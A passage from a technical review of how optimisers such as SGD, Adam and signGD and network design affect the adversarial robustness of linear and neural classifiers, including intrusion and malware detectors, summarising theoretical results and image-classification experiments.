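The norm of the weights that matters is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker's budget. For an L∞ budget, the dual is the L1 norm, which gives the formula already used for intrusion detectors. Under an L2 budget, the attacker changes the score most by moving the input parallel to $w$, and the dual norm is again L2. An L1 budget caps the total change across all features, so the attacker puts all of it into the feature with the largest weight, and the dual norm is L∞. For a given score, weights with a smaller dual norm give more protection against the corresponding attack.

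Now suppose that some linear detector classifies every training example correctly, and scale its weights so that the smallest value of $y_i\, s(x_i)$ is 1, where the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Every training example is then at least $1/\|w\|_*$ from the boundary. The most robust detector is the one that solves

$$\min_{w} \|w\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, s(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

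In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) calls the solution the maximally robust classifier and contrasts it with adversarial training. Adversarial training fixes the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in advance and may lose accuracy if the data do not allow that much robustness. The maximally robust classifier has the largest $\epsilon$ at which it still classifies every perturbed training example correctly, so it loses no training accuracy.

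### Which minimum-norm solution an optimiser finds

An ordinary optimiser can find a maximally robust linear classifier without extra computation if the optimiser matches the attack. Faghri derives this by combining the minimum-norm formulation with earlier results on implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given length. When length is measured in the L2 norm, this is gradient descent. With the L∞ norm, it is signGD, which moves every weight by the same amount. With the L1 norm, it is a form of coordinate descent that moves only the weight with the largest gradient. On data that a linear model can separate, with the logistic or exponential loss and suitably small steps, each method approaches the direction whose weights are smallest in the norm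 that defines it.

One positive training example with features $(4, 1)$ is enough to show the effect. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along $(4, 1)$, signGD along $(1, 1)$ and coordinate descent along $(1, 0)$. The table lists the smallest change to the example that reaches the decision boundary, with each weight vector scaled so that the example scores 1.

| Optimiser | Weights | L2 attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
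|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.235, 0.059) | 4.12 | 3.40 | 4.25 |
| signGD | (0.200, 0.200) | 3.54 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.250, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Each of the three methods is best against one type of attack. SignGD is the weakest of the three against L∞ attacks, which make up most attacks on detectors, even though it controls the L∞ norm of the weights.

Adam resembles signGD only while its gradients are large compared with the constant $\epsilon_0$ in its denominator. On separable data, the logistic loss and its gradients shrink towards zero. Once the gradients are far below $\epsilon_0$, every weight has nearly the same denominator, so Adam's step is proportional to its running average of the gradient, as in SGD with momentum. With the default $\epsilon_0 = 10^{-8}$, ordinary training would usually stop long before that. Muon, a newer optimiser,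 orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix. A linear detector has only one row of weights, and orthogonalising a single row only rescales it to unit length, so in this setting Muon should behave like gradient descent rather than Adam.

The architecture also affects which attacks a model resists. Faghri shows that gradient descent makes linear convolutional networks, which compute a linear function through convolutional layers, robust to changes with an L∞ limit on their Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the different frequencies in the change). A fully connected linear network can represent the same functions, but gradient descent makes it robust to changes with an L2 limit instead. Both guarantees apply to the training examples, after training has run long enough to approach its limit.

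### A problem on which adaptive methods do worse

Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, compared the two families of optimiser on a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues devised in 2017 to show that adaptive methods can generalise badly. The model is linear and the loss is the squared error. Each example has these features:

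- one feature equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$;
- two features that are always 1;
- a block of five features that belongs to that example alone. A positive example has a 1 in the first of the five and zeros in the rest, while a negative example has a 1 in all five.

Each example has its own block of features, which is zero in every other example. The first feature is enough to classify every example, but the unique features also fit the training labels perfectly, so infinitely many weight vectors give zero training error.

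In this example, adaptive methods that start at zero give weights of equal size to all features with a nonzero first gradient. That gradient has size $n$ for the label feature, where $n$ is the number of examples, and size 1 for each unique feature. Adaptive methods divide each gradient by a measure of its past size, so the first step depends only on the gradient's sign. After that step, the weights are $\tau$ on the label feature, the constant features and the unique features of positive examples, and $-\tau$ on the unique features of negative examples. A positive training example then has the score $\tau(1+1+1+1) = 4\tau$, and a negative one has $\tau(-1+1+1-5) = -4\tau$. All the errors are the same size, so the next gradient is a multiple of the first, and the pattern repeats until the scores equal the labels at $\tau = 1/4$.

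SGD preserves the difference in size. Each step adds a linear combination of training examples to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest L2 norm. Every example contributes to the label feature, so that feature gets most of the weight.

For 10 positive and 10 negative examples, Khoury's formulas give the following weights and limits. The last column shows the ideal detector, which uses only the label feature.

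| | Adaptive | SGD | Label feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 0.25 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.25 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Weight of each unique feature, positive examples | 0.25 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Weight of each unique feature, negative examples | −0.25 | −0.042 | 0 |
| Score of a new positive example | 0.75 | 0.954 | 1 |
| Score of a new negative example | 0.25 (wrong) | −0.792 | −1 |
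| L1 norm of the weights | 15.75 | 3.49 | 1 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 1.98 | 0.934 | 1 |
| L∞ change tolerated, positive and negative | 0.048, none | 0.27, 0.23 | 1, 1 |
| L2 change tolerated, positive and negative | 0.38, none | 1.02, 0.85 | 1, 1 |

Each tolerance is the score divided by the dual norm. The adaptive solution puts weights of equal size on $3 + 10 + 5 \times 10 = 63$ features, so its L∞ tolerance is $3/63 = 0.048$ and its L2 tolerance is $3/\sqrt{63} = 0.38$. The formula printed in Khoury gives an L2 tolerance of 0.41 because the proof treats the five unique features of a negative example as sharing a single change with weight 5, when they are five separate features, each with weight 1. Correcting this does not change the rate at which robustness falls.

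The argument about adaptive methods does not strictly apply when the two classes have equally many examples. The gradient of the constant features is proportional to the number of positive examples minus the number of negative ones, so with 10 of each it starts at zero. With one more positive example the argument applies, and the limits are 0.047 and 0.375.

Each further training example brings new features. The adaptive solution gives each of them a weight of 0.25 in absolute value, which adds to what an attacker can exploit, while the score of a new example stays the same. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the limits are

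$$\frac{3}{3 + n_+ + 5n_-} \;\; (\text{L}\infty) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{\sqrt{3 + n_+ + 5n_-}} \;\; (\text{L2}).$$

At 100 examples of each class, they have fallen to 0.005 and 0.12. SGD spreads a nearly fixed total weight over the unique features, so each one gets less weight as their number grows. The absolute weights sum to about 4 in the limit and the score approaches 1, which leaves an L∞ tolerance of about 1/4. The many tiny weights hardly affect the L2 norm, and the L2 tolerance approaches 1.

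The adaptive solution's weights have the smallest possible L∞ norm, 0.25, because a positive training example has only four non-zero features and needs at least one weight that large to reach a score of 1. Khoury remarks that one might have expected small weights in this norm to make the adaptive solution more robust than the SGD solution to L∞ attacks, but by the dual-norm argument they protect against L1 attacks. On a new positive example, the adaptive solution tolerates an L1 change of $0.75/0.25 = 3$ and the SGD solution only $0.954/0.873 = 1.09$.

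This reversal matters for malware detectors because flipping $k$ yes-or-no features is an L1 change of size $k$. The hardened version of DREBIN that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded also limited the size of each weight so that an attacker would have to change more features. But the advantage depends on which features the attacker can change. Suppose a positive score means malicious, and the attacker cannot alter the label feature but can add features found in benign programs. Adding the five unique features of one benign training example lowers the adaptive score from 0.75 to $-0.5$, so the malware evades detection. The same addition lowers the SGD score only from 0.954 to 0.746, and the attacker would need 23 such features to evade detection.

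The adaptive detector in this problem also fails without any attack. A new example's unique features have zero weight because they never appeared in training, so its score is $\tau(y + 2)$, which is positive for both labels. The detector therefore labels every unseen example positive, and a simple check on held-out data would reveal this. The harder case in practice is two networks with nearly equal accuracy but different robustness, which this construction does not provide. Khoury's experiments on two image datasets, discussed later, produced a less one-sided result.

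### Adversarial training in the linear case

Adversarial training can make the choice of optimiser irrelevant for a linear model. If the error on training example $i$ is $r_i = w^{\top}x_i - y_i$, the worst permitted change increases its absolute value by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so the attacker's inner problem has an exact solution. The training objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \left(|r_i| + \epsilon\,\|w\|_*\right)^2 .$$

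For L2 attacks, Khoury proves that this function is convex and has a single minimum for every budget except $\epsilon = 1/\|w_{\mathrm{SGD}}\|_2$, where $w_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ is the minimum-L2 solution. At any other budget, all optimisers that reliably minimise convex functions therefore end at the same weights, whereas in standard training they could reach different perfect fits.

These weights may differ from the ones that SGD finds under standard training. In the problem above, the two are the same if $\epsilon$ is at most $\min\{2c/(1+c),\, 2/(1+c)\}$, where $c$ is the ratio of positive to negative examples. This bound is 1 when the classes are balanced and 0.4 when one class is four times as large as the other. Khoury shows that the bound is close to the true limit for all but small datasets. Intrusion data are often far more unbalanced than four to one, so adversarial training could change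 even an SGD-trained linear detector.

L2 adversarial training also does not recover the ideal detector, which uses only the label feature. Its solution is always a combination of training examples, and every such combination that uses the label feature also puts some weight on the unique features. The proof does not extend to L∞ adversarial training, which Khoury thinks is unlikely to have a unique solution.

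### Gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks

SGD's solution to the linear problem is robust because its weight norm is small, so it takes a large change in the input to change the output much. In a network with a hidden layer, a small weight norm does not guarantee this. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient descent can find a non-robust network even when a robust one would fit the same data.

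They study networks with one hidden ReLU layer,

$$N_\theta(x) = \sum_{j} v_j\, \phi(w_j^{\top}x + b_j),$$

where $\theta$ collects all the weights and biases. Training uses the logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their starting point is an earlier theorem about such networks. If gradient flow ever makes the total loss small enough that every training example is correctly classified, the direction of $\theta$ converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of

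$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

Such a point, called a KKT point, need not even be a local minimum. The problem looks like the linear one, but $\|\theta\|$ measures all the network's parameters together, and a network with a small $\|\theta\|$ can still have a decision boundary close to its inputs.

An example from the paper, here with 100 features, shows how. Each of the 100 training examples, half of them positive, has the value 10 in one feature of its own and 0 elsewhere. Each example has one hidden unit, with an output weight of $+1$ or $-1$ to match its label. In the first network, each unit has weight 0.2 on its example's feature and bias $-1$, so it outputs 1 on that example. The unit outputs 0 until that feature exceeds 5, so small changes to the other features have no effect, and flipping a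 decision takes an L2 change of at least 5.

In the second network, each unit has weight 0.1 and no bias. Each unit still outputs 1 on its own example, but any increase in its feature affects the score. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.4 to each of the 50 features that belong to negative examples. Each addition lowers the score by 0.04, so together they move it from $1$ to $-1$ with an L2 change of only 2.83. The squared parameters sum to 204 in the first network and 101 in the second, so the fragile network is the better solution to the minimisation. With 10,000 features, the corresponding distances are 50 for the first network and still 2.83 for the second.

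The general theorem assumes $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, with at least a fixed share $c$ in each class. The examples must be nearly perpendicular to one another: if $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, then

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Under these assumptions, a sufficiently wide network exists for which any successful attack needs an L2 change of order $\sqrt{d}$. Yet at every KKT point, a single direction

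$$z = \eta \sum_{i} y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right),$$

flips all the training examples. The attacker subtracts $z$ from the positive ones and adds it to the negative ones. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$ and $p$ stays bounded, the length of $z$ stays bounded too, while the robust network's tolerance keeps growing.

The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which force each hidden unit's weights to be a combination of the training examples:

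$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \phi'_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $\phi'_{ij}$ is the slope of unit $j$ on example $i$. Units with a positive output weight therefore contain positive examples with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign, and units with a negative output weight have the signs reversed. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example lowers the input to every unit of the first kind and raises it for every unit of the second. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the remaining terms are too small to undo this.

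Under these assumptions, every training score is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at a KKT point, so the attacker has to lower a positive example's score by 2. Vardi and colleagues divide the change into two stages. The first lifts any negative-output units that are below their thresholds, and the second raises their combined output enough to move the score from $+1$ to $-1$.

The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that training reaches the required loss. Since $z$ depends only on the training data, the same change defeats every network that gradient flow could reach. An attacker who had that data and knew that the assumptions held would not need the trained weights or a substitute model.

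These assumptions exclude most detection datasets. Zaro's detector uses 82 features, so even with perfectly perpendicular examples the theorem would cover at most 27 training flows. The theorem also concerns only attacks on training examples. A corollary allows larger datasets, but it applies the same conditions to the examples exactly on the margin ($y_i N_\theta(x_i) = 1$) and guarantees adversarial changes only for them.

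Vardi and colleagues also tested datasets larger than the theorem covers, using randomly labelled synthetic points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They trained on up to $d^{1.5}$ points (about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions) with SGD in batches of 5,000, until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the points then had margins within 10% of the smallest. Shifting these points along a single direction, by much less than $\sqrt{d}$, flipped the classification of all of them. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made little difference. The fragility thus extends to these larger datasets, at least for random points without clusters.

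### Clustered data and new examples

Real attacks come in kinds, and flows of one kind resemble each other, which violates the assumption of nearly perpendicular examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, replace it with an assumption about clusters. The data come from $k$ equally likely Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most 1 in each coordinate. More precisely, they require

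$$k\left(\max_{i \ne j}|\mu_i^{\top}\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d + 1}{10},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. The network, the losses and gradient flow are as before. The training set needs at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, and $d$ must be large enough for the theorem's upper bound on that number to exceed it.

With high probability over the training data, every KKT point then classifies nearly all new examples correctly. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the predictions on nearly all new examples, although a network exists that is robust to changes of $\sqrt{d}/8$. The same training process therefore produces both good test accuracy and poor robustness.

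Comparing two detectors shows the role of $k$. The robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, with a negative bias, so its output near a given example depends on only one direction. A linear detector that sums the cluster centres, each signed by its label, depends on all $k$ directions, so an attacker can make a small change along each. Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks, though nonlinear, share this sensitivity.

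The theorem still does not apply to a detector with 82 features, because for two clusters it would require at least 39 training examples and at most 7. Malware detectors can have far more features, but many apps request the same permissions, so the centres of malware families are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular unless the data is transformed.

### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep gradient flow and the clusters but change the hidden units. Their data have $K$ subclasses grouped into two classes, with perpendicular centres of length 1 and little noise around each centre. They replace ReLU with a polynomial version,

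$$\frac{\phi(w^{\top}x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is ordinary ReLU when $p = 1$. For an input of length 1, the new activation multiplies the ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Units therefore respond weakly to inputs that point in a different direction.

With six positive subclasses, for example, a unit that points at the average of their centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ with each one. At $p = 3$, the activation reduces this unit's response to each centre to a sixth of the ReLU value. A unit that points at one centre keeps its full response to that centre, so early in training the gradient favours individual subclasses over the average.

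Min and Vidal compare the two detectors that they expect training to produce. One has units that point at the average of each class, and an attack of L2 size just above $1/\sqrt{K}$ defeats it, where $K$ is the number of subclasses. With ten subclasses, this threshold is 0.32, and the attacker reaches the boundary by moving the input 0.1 along each of the ten centres, in the direction that favours the wrong class. The other detector has units for the individual subclasses and tolerates changes up to about $\sqrt{2}/2 = 0.71$, however many subclasses there are. No detector can do better, because perpendicular centres of length 1 are only $\sqrt{2}$ apart and a boundary has to pass between them.

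Both detectors classify clean data well, so training for ordinary accuracy does not favor the second. Min and Vidal prove the two robustness limits for detectors they construct. The limits hold with high probability when the number of features is large relative to the noise and $K^2 \log K$. They conjecture that gradient flow reaches these detectors, assuming very small random starting weights, a wide network, enough data and long training. For the robust detector, the conjecture also requires $p$ to be at least 3 but not too large.

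Their partial proof covers only the early phase of training, when the hidden units are still small and mainly change direction, and it uses the exact subclass centres as training data. *Feature Averaging* (2024) later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setup, with fixed output weights and extra conditions on the training settings. This result supports the explanation of why ReLU networks are fragile, but not the claim that gradient flow finds the robust alternative.

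Min and Vidal's experiments support that claim. They used SGD to train networks with 2,000 hidden units on synthetic data with 1,000 features and ten subclasses. At $p = 1$ the dominant units aligned with the two class averages, and at $p = 3$ they aligned with all ten subclass centres. The $p = 3$ network was much more robust to L2 PGD.

They also used Adam to train networks with initial weights of ordinary size to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Networks with larger $p$ resisted an adaptive version of L∞ PGD better and were slightly more accurate on clean images, even though their units did not learn the individual digits. The benefit therefore does not depend on the exact conditions of the theory. For a detector whose attack class combines several kinds of attack, the choice of activation might matter more than the choice between SGD and Adam, but nobody has shown this on traffic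 or malware.

The two-layer proofs show that replacing Adam with plain gradient descent does not guarantee robustness, even when the data would allow a robust network. They do not show which optimiser gives more robust networks, because they rely on gradient flow approaching particular points of an L2 minimisation problem, and an adaptive method need not approach the same points.

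## SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested whether adaptive methods produce more fragile networks than SGD. They applied standard training to the same image classifiers with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, then attacked them all with the same perturbation budgets.

### Training and attacks

The seven datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers), Caltech101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). The network for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The network for the other five was PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network.

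Ma and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimiser and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. The chosen starting rates were between 0.05 and 0.3 for SGD and between 0.0002 and 0.001 for the adaptive methods. Training lasted 200 epochs. To isolate the optimiser's effect, they switched off weight decay (which shrinks all the weights a little at every step), batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch), and momentum in SGD and RMSProp. They trained three networks from different starting weights for each dataset and optimiser.

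They then measured test accuracy under Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L∞ attacks, each at three strengths. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a suite that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Its standard form combines gradient-based attacks with a query attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results.

Each headline figure matches the mean of one noise result, one L2 result and one L∞ result for that dataset. The match is exact for six datasets and within about 0.1 points for CIFAR-10. The table lists the noise and attack strengths that reproduce these figures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's top five predictions.

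| Dataset | Noise variance, L2 budget, L∞ budget | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 1.0, 0.07 | 77.97% | 65.64% | 63.54% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 | 77.95% | 67.60% | 71.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007, 0.1, 1/255 | 63.21% | 57.71% | 56.47% |
| CIFAR-100 (top five) | 0.007, 0.3, 4/255 | 55.65% | 45.25% | 47.55% |
| SVHN | 0.005, 0.2, 2/255 | 69.08% | 65.60% | 65.37% |
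| Caltech101 (top five) | 0.05, 1.0, 4/255 | 71.42% | 55.03% | 53.16% |
| Imagenette | 0.01, 0.5, 1/255 | 67.59% | 58.86% | 57.98% |

SGD leads the better of the two adaptive methods by 3.5 to 16.4 points. On unmodified images, the three optimisers differ by 3.0 points on Caltech101 and by less than 1.4 points on each of the other datasets.

The direction of these leads is more informative than their size. Ma and colleagues chose the strengths to make the gaps between optimisers similar across datasets, so the size of the gaps partly reflects that choice. A third of each average also comes from random noise, which is not an attack. On Caltech101, Adam trails SGD by 39 points under noise but by only 3.8 under the L2 attack and 6.4 under the L∞ attack.

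Across the seven datasets and six attack settings, SGD has the highest top-1 accuracy in 41 of 42 comparisons. The exception is the weakest L2 attack on CIFAR-100, where RMSProp leads by 0.4 points. Some of the smaller gaps could be chance. The adversarial accuracies are all multiples of a thirtieth of a point, as they would be if three networks were each attacked on 1,000 images. A sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

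On FashionMNIST, SGD has the highest clean accuracy of the three optimizers and is also the most robust. This counts against the explanation that SGD simply trades a little accuracy for robustness, although it does have the lowest clean accuracy on the other six datasets.

None of the networks is robust in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255 reduce accuracy to 0.93% for the network trained with SGD, 0.33% for RMSProp and 0.20% for Adam.

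### Batch normalisation, transformers and audio

Most modern image networks use batch normalisation, so Ma and colleagues repeated the PreActResNet18 experiments with it turned on. SGD still usually performed best, although RMSProp matched or beat it in a few settings on Caltech101. On CIFAR-100, SGD now had the highest accuracy both on clean images and under both types of attack.

In some settings, batch normalisation affected robustness more than the choice of optimiser did. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, it cut the SGD network's accuracy from 21.27% to 9.14%. The Adam network without batch normalisation reached 13.93%, so switching from Adam to SGD and adding batch normalisation at the same time would have made the network less robust.

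Adding momentum to SGD changed little on most datasets, but on Imagenette it raised accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255 from 47.23% to 56.43%. Momentum is therefore unlikely to explain Adam's weakness. Adam's separate step size for each weight is the more plausible cause.

The vision-transformer result is much weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues took ViT-B/16, a transformer that others had already trained on ImageNet with Adam, froze its main body and trained only the final classification part on Imagenette. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 6.2% with SGD, 5.1% with Adam and 5.0% with RMSProp, and at 1.0 it was zero for all three. The three networks share nearly all their weights, so the experiment provides little evidence of how SGD and Adam would compare if each trained a whole transformer.

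All three optimisers also started at a learning rate of 0.01 in that test. This matters because *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that how much robustness ViT-B/16 lost in fine-tuning depended on the combination of optimiser and learning rate. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, the model lost far less robustness at a rate of 0.00001 than at 0.001. That paper studied robustness to shifts in the image data, not to attacks.

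Ma and colleagues also trained an audio classifier on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words. All three optimisers reached close to 85% clean accuracy. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 0.0005, accuracy was 36.71% with SGD, 30.95% with RMSProp and 29.20% with Adam. This extends the finding beyond images, but every optimiser used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times Adam's default, which may have hurt Adam's results.

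### Frequencies the network does not need

Ma and colleagues explain the gap through the frequencies in the data. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is a reversible transform that rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform shade at the lowest frequency to a fine checkerboard at the highest. In natural photographs, the low frequencies carry most of the energy.

Ma and colleagues first removed either the weakest or the highest-frequency components from the training images, then tested the resulting networks on unmodified images. Accuracy stayed high even with more than half of the components gone. The researchers call the removed components irrelevant frequencies because a network can classify well without them.

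These frequencies are irrelevant to the task, and standard training does not sufficiently constrain the weights a network gives them. A robust network gives them no weight, while a fragile one may give them large weights whose effects cancel on ordinary images but not on altered ones.

If this explanation is right, networks trained with different optimisers should respond similarly to low-frequency noise and differently to high-frequency noise. To test this, Ma and colleagues divided the spectrum into ten bands with equal numbers of components and added Gaussian noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. In the higher bands, the effect on SGD-trained networks quickly disappeared, while Adam and RMSProp networks continued to lose accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

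The pattern fits the explanation and varies between datasets, as expected if each has its own irrelevant frequencies. But testing with random noise only shows which frequency bands have the extra sensitivity, and does not establish that the L2 and L∞ attacks succeed by exploiting those bands.

### The risk of a linear model with zero error

A linear model shows how unneeded weights add to the damage an attacker can do. Let $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{w}$ be the input and the weights after the DCT. The transform preserves lengths and inner products, so the score is still $\tilde{w}^{\top}\tilde{x}$ and an L2 budget means the same as before. Suppose that the correct output is $\tilde{w}^{*\top}\tilde{x}$ for some true weights $\tilde{w}^*$, and that the loss is half the squared error. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the loss becomes

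$$\frac{1}{2}\left( (\tilde{w} - \tilde{w}^*)^{\top}\tilde{x} + \tilde{w}^{\top}\delta \right)^2 .$$

A model with zero error on ordinary data makes the first term vanish for every input. What remains is $\frac{1}{2}(\tilde{w}^{\top}\delta)^2$. By the dual-norm rule above, the attacker can make $|\tilde{w}^{\top}\delta|$ as large as $\epsilon\,\|\tilde{w}\|_2$ and no larger. The adversarial risk, meaning the average loss under the worst permitted change, is therefore

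$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\|\tilde{w}\|_2^2 .$$

For example, suppose inputs have three frequencies and only the first carries any signal. The weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ then give the same score on every ordinary input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can move the first model's score by 0.1, for a risk of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.01 = 0.005$. Against the second model, the attacker spreads the change equally over all three frequencies and moves the score by 0.173, for a risk of 0.015.

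The formula applies only to L2 attacks. Under an L∞ budget on the pixels, the L1 norm of the pixel weights replaces the L2 norm.

### How signGD adds weight where none is needed

Suppose an image has three pixels in a row and the middle one is always the average of its neighbours. Its highest-frequency DCT coefficient, $(x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3)/\sqrt{6}$, is then always zero.

For a linear model, the gradient is a combination of the inputs, so its middle entry is also the average of the other two, as in $(3, 1, -1)$, for example. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, and since $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$, the weight on the highest frequency keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

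SignGD replaces the gradient with its signs, $(1, 1, -1)$, which no longer follow the rule. The highest-frequency part of this step is $(1 - 2 - 1)/\sqrt{6} = -0.82$ times the learning rate. SignGD subtracts the step, so the irrelevant weight rises by 0.82 times the learning rate, although this weight cannot affect the loss on any training input. The drift depends on the signs of the pixel gradients. If the gradient were $(3, 2, 1)$, all the signs would agree and the irrelevant weight would not change.

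The drift stops growing when the weight on the lowest frequency reaches its correct value and begins to oscillate around it. From then on, successive changes to the irrelevant weight roughly cancel. The weight that has already built up remains, because the loss does not depend on it.

Ma and colleagues ran this three-frequency problem with true weights of 5 and 10 on the relevant frequencies and a starting weight of 0.02 on the irrelevant one. All the optimisers reduced the ordinary loss to nearly zero. SignGD's adversarial risk was 1.146 times that of gradient descent, which by the formula above implies a weight of about 4.3 in absolute value on the irrelevant frequency. Adam followed a similar path to SignGD, and Adam and RMSProp ended with a higher adversarial risk than gradient descent.

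The proof that signGD does worse assumes that the weights start near zero, that the relevant weights are strong, and that the second frequency has much less energy than the first. Under these assumptions, signGD's adversarial risk is at most about three times that of gradient descent. SGD also does better on Khoury's linear problem, although there the surplus weight goes to features specific to single training examples.

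Gradient descent does not find the most robust solution here either, because it leaves the random starting weights at irrelevant frequencies unchanged. If there are many such frequencies, these weights can add up to a large norm. Starting from zero would avoid this problem in a linear model. Weight decay would also help with both optimisers, because it shrinks weights that the loss does not constrain. The main experiments did not use weight decay, so the gap they found may be larger than the gap between networks trained with it.

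### How much the Lipschitz bounds explain

The linear formula has no exact counterpart for deep networks. Ma and colleagues instead use the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so they multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound. The table lists these bounds next to the mean accuracy under the L2 and L∞ attacks from the first table, excluding the noise results.

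| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSProp | Attacked accuracy, SGD | Attacked accuracy, Adam | Attacked accuracy, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 69.1% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 3.83 | 8.12 | 5.11 | 74.8% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 | 28.70 | 37.75 | 60.7% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (top five) | 40.41 | 41.87 | 41.71 | 49.7% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
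| SVHN | 22.65 | 30.45 | 28.31 | 56.7% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Caltech101 (top five) | 18.53 | 26.20 | 45.84 | 68.4% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Imagenette | 23.99 | 28.55 | 27.11 | 59.0% | 52.4% | 50.4% |

SGD has the lowest bound and the highest accuracy on every dataset. Between Adam and RMSProp, the network with the lower bound is more robust on five of the seven datasets. Caltech101 fits the explanation better here than in the original averages, where Adam's poor result under noise hid its 20-point advantage over RMSProp under attack.

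However, the differences in the bound are not proportional to the differences in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RMSProp's bound is 32% higher than Adam's, yet their averaged robust accuracies are close, at 56.47% for RMSProp and 57.71% for Adam. Adam's bound is only 7% higher than SGD's, but SGD's accuracy is 5.5 points higher. Leaving out the noise, SGD leads Adam by 3.4 points and Adam leads RMSProp by 3.3, so the 7% and 32% increases in the bound go with about the same loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SGD's bound is only 3% below RMSProp's, but its accuracy under attack is 5.6 points higher.

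Multiplying layer constants can give a very loose Lipschitz bound, partly because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme example, a language model with a bound of $10^{264}$ whose internal values never exceeded 160 on a large batch of text.

A second difficulty is that even an exact Lipschitz constant does not determine robustness by itself. Multiplying the output layer of the hand-worked network by 40 makes its Lipschitz constant 40 times larger but leaves every decision unchanged. Robustness at an input depends on the constant relative to the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that for a network with Lipschitz bound $L$, no L2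 attack within budget $\epsilon$ can change a correct answer if the margin is greater than $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$.

If the CIFAR-10 bounds are read as L2 bounds, a perturbation budget of 0.1 requires a margin of 3.8 for the SGD network, 4.1 for Adam and 5.3 for RMSProp. The comparison omits the size of SGD's margins, so it is unclear whether its lower requirement is an advantage. The Lipschitz results support the proposed mechanism, but they do not show that it accounts for most of the gap.

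### Whether the mechanism carries over to traffic and malware

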